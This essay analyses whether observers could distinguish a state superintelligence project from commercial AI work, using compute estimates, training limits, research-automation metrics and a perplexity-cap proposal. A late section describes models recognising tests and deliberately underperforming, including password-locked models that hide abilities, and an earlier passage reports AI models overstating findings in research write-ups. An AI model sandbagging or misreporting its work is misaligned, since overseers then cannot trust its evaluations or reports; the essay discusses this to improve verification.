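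### A worked example in Texas

The Abilene site, which Oracle equips and OpenAI uses, is about as well documented as a data centre can be. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers its construction from land clearing in May 2024 to eight finished buildings in November 2026.

The power figure comes from the companies. The site's developer, Crusoe, had reported 103 MW of IT power per building. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, with a total of 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer. That also works out to 103 MW per building, so all eight total 824 MW.

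Epoch AI estimates that the first building holds about 50,000 Nvidia processors, so each uses roughly 2.06 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. Dividing 824 megawatts by 2.06 kilowatts gives 400,000 processors. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they equal roughly 1.02 million H100s. At Epoch AI's standard rate of about $38 billion per gigawatt, the site cost around $31 billion.

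The error range depends on the evidence available to the analyst. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Abilene, that would give a range of 590 to 1,150 MW, or about 730,000 to 1.43 million H100-equivalents if the assumed chip type is right. That range is reasonable for a site where analysts have only pictures of the cooling equipment, but it is probably too wide for Abilene, where six separate estimates of a building's total power, including cooling, fell between 139 and 190 MW.

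A bigger doubt about Abilene is whether the last two buildings were running in November, which nobody had announced. Epoch AI estimated the date from one of them, which looked in March much as an earlier building had looked seven months before it opened. Without those two buildings the total is 764,000. Analysts often have to judge whether a finished building is in use from small signs, such as the number of cars parked outside, vapour over the cooling towers, and the coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in an image.

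Epoch AI estimates that its directory covers 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are public. Another group would also have some trouble reproducing the figures from the same satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately. Two governments would have to agree on a method before they could rely on such estimates.

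### How large would a state project be?

The best-known estimate of how large a US project could be comes from Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* They assumed that the government pooled the country's private AI computing and spent 0.8% of national income, about $244 billion a year, the same share as the Apollo programme at its peak. They concluded that by the end of 2027 such a project could have computing power equal to 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about 500 times what xAI used for Grok 3, the largest model when they wrote.

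They put the electricity at 7.4 GW, which looks low. At Abilene's ratio of power to H100-equivalents, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 GW, or perhaps 16 GW if most of the chips were a generation better. Much of the gap seems to arise because they multiplied the power by 0.4, the share of their peak speed that chips reach in training. But a chip working at 40% of its peak speed uses far more than 40% of its peak power, and Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity.

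With either figure, a project of that size on one site would be unmistakable. The largest known site in November 2026 had about 1 GW, and the largest under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 GW in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. But a state would have little reason to build it that way. Berg and Ho calculate that just putting existing chips under one organisation would multiply the computing available to the largest project by four or five. The government could do that by contract, without changing how the buildings look from above.

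The chips would not have to be in one place either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW network of sites near existing power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. The network could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. An observer who looked at one site at a time would see ordinary commercial data centres.

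High spending is also a much weaker sign of a national project than it used to be. Spending on the scale of Apollo would once have suggested that a government was involved. But by the first quarter of 2026, American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had reached 1.4% of GDP, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and most of the largest builders were companies with commercial customers. Several companies can also share one site, as Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI do at Colossus 2.

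A state project might also be much smaller than Berg and Ho's. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build systems beyond human ability with sites of about a million H100-equivalents, so a government could presumably make a serious attempt with a site that size. Such a site would then be almost as likely to exist without a national project as with one, so finding it would be very weak evidence of a project. Any threshold set above the largest commercial site would soon have the same problem, because the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a threshold of twice today's largest site would be passed around the middle of 2027.

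Scale is more useful for ruling out a project than for confirming one. A country with 20,000 H100-equivalents and no way to get more is unlikely to be close to superintelligence, whatever its leaders say. But an analyst can draw that conclusion only if the chip count is nearly complete.

### Chips that nobody has located

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much computing power a state could hide. In its *AI 2040*, a scenario with policy proposals, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to slow AI down, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The agreement would fail if either country could hide enough chips for a secret project.

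*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who helped to write the scenario, says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and many of the others can be traced through the chip companies' customer records. Both countries would then move the chips to licensed sites open to each other's auditors, and factories would sell new chips only to licensed customers.

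The figure is an estimate for an imagined future. It assumes that Washington carries out its policies competently, that China starts diverting chips only a year before the agreement, that the chip companies and their customers have kept usable records, and that both governments let inspectors check those records. Under these assumptions, the 80% range for the share of the world's AI computing that China could keep back without giving the United States unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4%. The missing 1.5% in the headline is therefore close to the top of that range.

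In one branch of the story, they give the hidden project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Their median estimate was 1.5 million before they allowed for the chance that someone would discover the project. They argue that a project with so little computing power would progress slowly, because computing power is a main driver of AI research. *Introducing Plan A* puts the time it would need to gain a decisive advantage at more than a decade.

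A quarter of 1% would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, a little smaller than the world's fifth-largest site in November 2026, which has 637,000. On Nvidia's recent chips, it would need around 400 MW. The estimate of a decade depends less on the secret project being small than on all the others being large and under inspection. It also depends on the secret project failing to find or steal better algorithms. The proposal would therefore let the agreed projects grow mainly by adding chips while holding back progress in algorithms, because a spy can copy algorithms but not chips.

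Today's records fall well short of what the scenario requires. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is already larger than the hidden project. It equals about 4% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted worldwide around the same time. Some of the smuggled chips may be in Chinese data centres that satellites have photographed many times. But accounting for them would require China's help, and a government planning to cheat could plausibly blame smuggling for gaps in the paperwork.

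### What DeepSeek did to the hardware watchers

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called R1. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, a few weeks after o1's full release. American export rules had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022, and people who judged Chinese AI by its hardware had expected a longer gap.

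Many of them then made the opposite mistake. In its technical report on V3, the model that R1 builds on, DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.6 million. It calculated this by pricing 2.8 million chip-hours at a rent of $2 an hour. The chips were 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with the export rules. Investors read the $5.6 million as the cost of catching up with OpenAI. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value.

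DeepSeek had stated in the same report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it also left out the cost of owning the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated a few days later that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000. The $1.6 billion is an outside estimate and is more than 250 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, but the two are compatible because DeepSeek's figure covers only the final computations, while SemiAnalysis's covers the servers of an organisation able to carry them out.

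Neither number would have helped an observer using satellite images. By the server figures that Berg and Ho use, 2,048 such chips draw less than 3 MW, while Epoch AI mostly looks for American sites that will reach about 100 MW. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from CSIS, a Washington research institute, endorses a warning by Gerard DiPippo of RAND that Western policymakers should not be surprised when China continues to catch up. But R1 was only about as good as an existing model, and DeepSeek could learn from what others had published. Matching the best models with few chips is easier than surpassing them, so the episode is weaker evidence that anyone could reach superintelligence on so few.

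### Limits measured in FLOP

Several proposals would limit computation regardless of who is in charge. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. The second limit is included because a trained model can achieve more when it runs on more computing power. This limit equals the combined peak 8-bit speed of about 50,000 H100 chips.

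A draft treaty by MIRI researchers is far stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Any chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fit into two standard servers and would take about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so someone who hid a cluster just under the size limit would gain little from it in the short term.

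The limits in the two proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, and DeepSeek-V3 falls between them. Its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be illegal under the MIRI draft but is about 1/300 of Aguirre's limit. The table shows how long the Abilene site would need for each amount of compute if its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, as Berg and Ho assume. It also includes the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report a training run, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

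| Training computation | FLOP | Time at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 21 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | About an hour |
| US reporting level, 2023 | 10²⁶ | 34 hours |
| Grok 3 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 6 days |
| Aguirre's limit | 10²⁷ | 2 weeks |
| National project in Berg and Ho | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8 years |

To check that a site's owner has kept to a limit, an inspector would therefore have to know what the chips were running as well as the site's capacity. Abilene could exceed Aguirre's limit in a fortnight and be used to answer customers' questions for the rest of the year. The hidden project in *AI 2040* could exceed the same limit in about a month.

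A fixed limit also catches more ordinary work over time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, it expects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If a government had chosen 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 as its sign of a superintelligence project, it would soon have had dozens of false alarms.

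Meanwhile the limit becomes easier to get under, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is *h* months, a run of size *L* after *t* months is worth as much as a run of

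*L* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

at the start. After three years at eight months per halving, a legal run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be worth about 23 times as much, or 2.3 × 10²⁸. The uncertainty in the halving time makes this anything from 6 times to nearly 150 times. After five years the central estimate is a factor of about 180, and a run within Aguirre's limit would be nearly as good as Berg and Ho's national project. To stand still, the treaty's parties would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²⁵ after three years.

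Ho and colleagues measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, which may not track the abilities that governments worry about. Some improvements in algorithms also help large training runs more than small ones, so a low limit might stay effective for longer than the formula implies. Researchers would find fewer improvements if they could not try them on large models, and the MIRI draft would also restrict some of the research. But algorithms could improve much faster than they did before 2023 if AI systems take over more of the research.

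Falling AI prices are poor evidence of this erosion, although people sometimes use them that way. The price of reaching a certain benchmark score is what a customer pays to run a finished model through the test. It falls when chips get cheaper, companies accept lower profits, or a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. None of these has to reduce the computation that went into the large model. A treaty body that lowered its training limit in step with prices could easily lower it too fast and forbid harmless work, or miss a breakthrough in training that had not yet reached any product.

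### Drawing the line at the factory

Abecassis preferred red lines at chip production or large concentrations of chips, which have the advantage of being physical. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. A rival could watch a factory for years before anyone used its chips to train a dangerous model, without having to guess how capable the next model would be.

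Chip factories, however, are about the worst place to look for signs that distinguish a national superintelligence project from ordinary AI development. The same production line supplies chips for a secret training run and for a bank's fraud detector, and the factory's staff may not know which chips are for which use. A government that threatened to sabotage chip factories would be threatening its rival's whole AI industry, which is what a red line was meant to prevent under MAIM. Controls on factories are better suited to a treaty in which both sides have agreed to limit everybody. Even then, they would affect only new supply. More than 15 million H100-equivalents already existed around the start of 2026, although if the stock grows as fast as *AI 2040* assumes, about thirteenfold in three years, it will soon consist mostly of newer chips.

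A threshold based on large concentrations of chips would exempt smaller users, but the largest concentrations are already commercial. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the threshold applies to single sites, developers can stay under it by spreading their chips across several connected sites. If it applies to owners, it has to account for companies that rent their chips, as OpenAI does from Oracle at the Abilene data centre.

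Tracking who uses the chips would come closest to distinguishing a national project from ordinary AI development. Suppose one organisation went from using a fifth of a country's AI computing to nearly all of it within a few months. A company might do that by buying its competitors, but customers, investors and competition authorities would normally make this difficult, so a government order is a likelier explanation. Berg and Ho describe this kind of consolidation, which would be a much better indicator than the size of any building. However, it is also what outside analysts measure least well. Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a site, it sometimes does not know who uses the site or how much of it they use, because rental agreements are often secret.

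## Can the use of the computing, or the ability of the models, tell them apart?

Two organisations could each have a million AI chips, with one using them to answer customers' questions and the other to run experiments for its next model. An observer who wants to know what a project is aiming at therefore needs to consider more than the number of chips, such as how the organisation divides its computing between kinds of work or what its models can do.

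### What the chips are doing

A frontier developer needs computing to serve customers, train new models and do internal research. Serving customers means running a finished model to answer their requests, which engineers call inference. The developer does internal research to learn how to build the next model, and much of this research consists of small training runs and tests.

Training and serving models produce different patterns of power use. In a large training run, each chip works on its own batch of text, then all the chips exchange corrections to the model before starting the next step, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model describes swings of tens of megawatts. When a model serves customers, requests arrive at different moments, so the swings mostly cancel out and total power use follows the working day. *Characterizing Power Management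 Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel et al., 2024) reports measurements from clusters at Microsoft. A training cluster peaked at 97% of its power allowance and could jump by more than a third within two seconds, while a cluster serving customers peaked at 79% and jumped by at most about 9%.

Training also produces regular bursts of network traffic, because the chips combine their corrections after every step. A model that serves customers usually runs on small groups of chips, and little data passes between groups. Training also uses more memory, typically about 16 bytes for each parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), because the chips store the parameter along with its latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. Serving takes 2 bytes or fewer per parameter, plus some working memory for each conversation. A model with a trillion parameters would fill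 about 16 terabytes in training and about 2 in service.

Computers can learn to recognise such patterns. Copos and Peisert, in *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), ran scientific programs on a rack of machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and identified them from the rack's electricity use alone up to 95% of the time, even with other activity in the background. In 2022, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published activity records from more than 3,000 jobs on the university's cluster, labelled by the type of neural network each job was training. Standard methods picked the right type out of 26 about 90% of the time.

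Those results are encouraging, but neither study tried to separate training from serving, and both used small machines whose users had no reason to hide anything. A state that wanted to disguise a training run could run pointless calculations on idle chips to keep power use steady. Ordinary companies already do this because large swings can disrupt the grid, so steady power use would not look suspicious.

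### Why reinforcement learning blurs the picture

A larger problem is that some training now looks like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task such as a maths problem, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, and it uses chips, memory and network in the same way as serving a customer. Epoch AI describes the training of reasoning models as a multi-stage pipeline that combines reinforcement learning with training on worked examples, so a single project's pattern of hardware use could change several times.

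A rough calculation shows how much of the time such a project might look like customer service. By a standard approximation, a model with *N* parameters needs 2*N* FLOP to write a token (a word or piece of a word) and 6*N* FLOP to learn from it. But writing is inefficient, because the chips spend much of the time waiting for memory. If they reach 10% of their peak speed when writing and 40% when learning, then

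time writing : time learning = 2*N* ÷ 0.10 : 6*N* ÷ 0.40 = 20 : 15.

The chips would spend 57% of their time on inference. If the developer also threw away half the attempts because the model learned nothing from them, the ratio of inference to training would be 40 to 15, and inference would take up 73% of the time.

An observer inside the building might still notice that the chips regularly received a new version of the model, that the text never left the site, and that demand didn't fall at night. But these clues have innocent explanations too. For example, companies sell overnight processing at a discount, which can keep demand up at night.

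Automated AI research, the activity that rivals fear most, would be even harder to distinguish, because the same AI agents also write code for ordinary customers. The two uses differ in who sent the request and what happens to the answer. Physical measurements show neither, so an inspector would need the operator's records, or equipment that can check the work without revealing its contents.

### The internal-research share

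If an inspector did have reliable records, a natural metric would be the share of an organisation's computing that goes on internal AI research:

research share = computing for internal AI research ÷ all computing the organisation uses

Both quantities could be measured in H100-equivalent hours over a year. Before two governments could apply the definition, they would have to decide whether the final training run counts as research (the example below leaves it out) and how to count a coding assistant that helps the same engineer with both an experiment and the company website.

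Analysts have started to estimate something similar. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out a method for estimating how much computing five American developers use for research and development (R&D) and for inference, including computing they rent. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 at about $7 billion, with roughly $5 billion going to R&D and $2 billion to serving customers. On those figures, R&D, including final training runs, took around 70% of the computing spending of a private company with one of the world's most popular products.

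Companies have better figures but publish few of them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate computing, how much of their R&D is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one of the results, which covers a single week. Anthropic also discussed limiting the share of computing available to AI research agents. Such a limit would come closer to the feared activity than a limit on research in general, but it would depend on how the company labels its own work.

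Even a perfectly measured research share would not separate a company from a state project. Suppose that each has a million H100-equivalents:

| Use | Company | State project |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 450,000, for paying customers | 450,000, for ministries, the army and state firms |
| Final training runs | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Internal AI research | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| **Research share** | **40%** | **40%** |

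The two would score the same even if the state had ordered its project to build superintelligence and the company only wanted a better chatbot. A project with no users would stand out, but so would some private firms. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, announced it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, which implies a research share close to 100%.

The share can also change for reasons unrelated to research. If the company in the table tripled the computing it used for customers and changed nothing else, its research share would fall from 40% to 21%. A state could lower its share in the same way by offering a free chatbot to the public.

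For this reason, the absolute amount is more informative. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The world had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at the time, so OpenAI's share comes to between 1.5 and 2.3 million. If OpenAI had devoted only 10% of that to research, its researchers would have had two to three times the capacity of Huawei's whole Horinger site.

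Small amounts of research computing can matter too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to training methods that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimated how much computing each took to develop. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. A low share of computing spent on research is therefore weak evidence that a developer isn't finding new ideas. It is somewhat better evidence that the developer isn't building superintelligence, which would presumably also require testing those ideas on large models.

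### Automated AI research as a marker

The most popular marker of dangerous ability is automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from the AI-assisted research that companies do today. A useful metric would measure how far a developer had moved from AI-assisted to automated research, and three candidates are already in use.

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share can't rise much further, and even 100% would not mark the start of automated research, because people could still be deciding what to build and which results to believe.

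The amount of code is no better. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A comment on an analysis of the figure by Thomas Kwa helps to explain why. Suppose that coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, the engineer could finish at most

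1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2

times as many projects, and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase suggests that engineers are now adding code they would not have bothered with before, or that AI has taken over much of the other work as well. The code count alone can't show which.

Anthropic has also tried to measure the whole research process. According to its September figures, its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Any such figure depends on how the company divides up the work and who judges which parts the AI leads. Epoch AI has drafted a common list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI can automate it, which would at least let companies answer the same questions. But a commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to measuring the fraction of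 work that AIs do at all, because having AIs changes what work a company takes on. If Claude built a thousand small tools that nobody would otherwise have wanted, its share would rise even if research went no faster.

### Measuring the speed-up

A rival mainly wants to know how much faster AI is making AI research. The easiest way to find out is to ask the researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

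There are good reasons to be cautious about such surveys. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a different Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR had shown that difficulty in a 2025 experiment, in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had worked 19% slower. AI has improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

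Inspection from inside a company should reveal more than observation from outside. Anthropic gave outside evaluators unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A foreign intelligence service will probably find the acceleration of AI R&D even harder to judge than these invited evaluators did.

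One disagreement about METR's results concerns what causes the acceleration. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR attributed 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing for experiments, and uses a simple model to separate the two:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

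If AI made the researchers four times as productive and their computing stayed the same, progress would be 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. It would be four times as fast only if the computing also quadrupled. When Tadepalli counts the extra computing as a separate cause, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the result does not depend on this exact equation. If the argument is right, an observer should track research computing alongside any measure of AI labour, because a project that automated its researchers without giving them more chips would soon lack the computing to run enough experiments.

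### Research that the models have not read about

Tests can measure the ability itself, without relying on a company's account of its staff. But most tests give the model a clear goal and an automatic score, and AI already does extremely well on such tasks. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

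Epoch AI designed a test that is closer to original research. As Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the models had to invent a new way of training AI that worked as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The score is the fraction of the human method's improvement that the AI's own method achieves:

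score = gain from the AI's method ÷ gain from the human method

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their write-ups also overstated their findings, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on AI to run a laboratory. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the task and already had information about the human method.

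This is strong evidence that those models, in that set-up, could not match one piece of good human research. It is weaker evidence about AI research in general, because the models were compared with a single method that human researchers had already found to work. The test is also hard to repeat, because once a paper is public, later models may have been trained on it. A treaty body that relied on such tests would need a steady supply of good unpublished discoveries.

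Other studies from 2026 also mostly find that AI is better at execution than at judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results. Anthropic had more success with agents that studied how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two people had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, whereas the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

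The newest results do little to change this. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on some of the work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as planning research projects, and the best two scored 65% on average. A November round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), raised the best score to 82%, but none of the six models reached the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. Over the same period, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. All these tests need access to the model, and outsiders could not test a secret project's most capable model.

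### The perplexity yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a single number that might avoid some of these problems. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track how well their models predict text. The measurement takes place after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. If a test passage has *n* tokens, and the model gives the correct token at position *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, then

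loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures this on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. When the loss reached about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

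Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own case for agreed limits in an essay that names no outside body to check them.

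There may not be much time to negotiate. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The faster rate is estimated from only a few models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the change in the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

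A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on FLOP, which weakens as algorithms improve. The perplexity limit applies to the result of pretraining, so a developer with better algorithms reaches it sooner and cannot avoid it by using fewer chips.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of what models can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general ability:

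| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could shift the number by changing how they train their models or format the test, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

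Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, since companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

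Loss is also hard to compare between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not how low they are. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,750, the first has a loss per token of 0.92 and the second 0.69, which falls within Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, provided both developers used the same text and neither had trained on it.

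A rival state would also face the problem that a developer can report an older model's loss instead of its newest model's. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with evaluators stationed inside the companies to check them. That would make cheating harder, but it would also bring back all the difficulties of measuring automated research.

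### Models that recognise tests

Any metric based on tests depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 examples, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have correctly identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls.

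A model that recognises a test could deliberately fail it, though it won't necessarily do so. A developer could also train a model to fail. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which performed poorly unless the request contained a secret phrase. Further training usually restored the hidden ability, even with only a few good examples, so inspectors who could retrain a model would have a decent chance of finding what it was hiding, but those who could only ask it questions might not. A low score has therefore become weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, though a high score in a fair test is still good evidence that it has one.

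### What a takeover would leave unchanged

Together, these metrics could reveal much about a project's aim. If an organisation used most of a very large stock of chips for research, had AI systems do most of that research and had few outside users, it would clearly care more about its next model than about present revenue. That would distinguish it from many ordinary businesses, but it would not prove that the organisation wanted superintelligence, because a developer might automate its research simply to make cheaper models.

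None of these measures shows who is in charge. If a government took control of a frontier company one weekend, kept all the staff and ordered them to build superintelligence, then on Monday the chips would be doing the same work as on Friday, AI would be writing the same share of the code, and the model's loss would be identical. Over the following months, the new managers might move chips from serving customers to research, and an inspector could notice. But a private company might do the same to keep its best model away from competitors. To find out who had given the order, the inspector would need to see the contracts and know who could dismiss the managers.

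## Can state control and secrecy tell them apart?

Governments usually gain influence over a company gradually, by paying for some of its work, buying shares or acquiring a legal right to inspect it. An observer can look for each of these separately, but each also occurs in arrangements that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

### Seven parts of state direction

Public funding is the easiest sign of state control to look for. Legislatures vote on budgets and agencies publish contracts, so outsiders can often work out what share of a laboratory's income comes from the state. But a high share doesn't prove there is a national project, because it could come from ordinary purchases, such as an army buying many chatbot subscriptions. A low share also proves little. Governments can hide spending, as American officials did when they hid most of the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion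 cost from all but a few members of Congress. And a government that only coordinated existing private laboratories might spend very little.

Share registers and land records show who owns a company and its buildings. But governments buy shares for many reasons. In August 2025, for example, the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel as industrial policy. A government can also own a laboratory without running it. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) gives the example of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy owns and a private partner operates.

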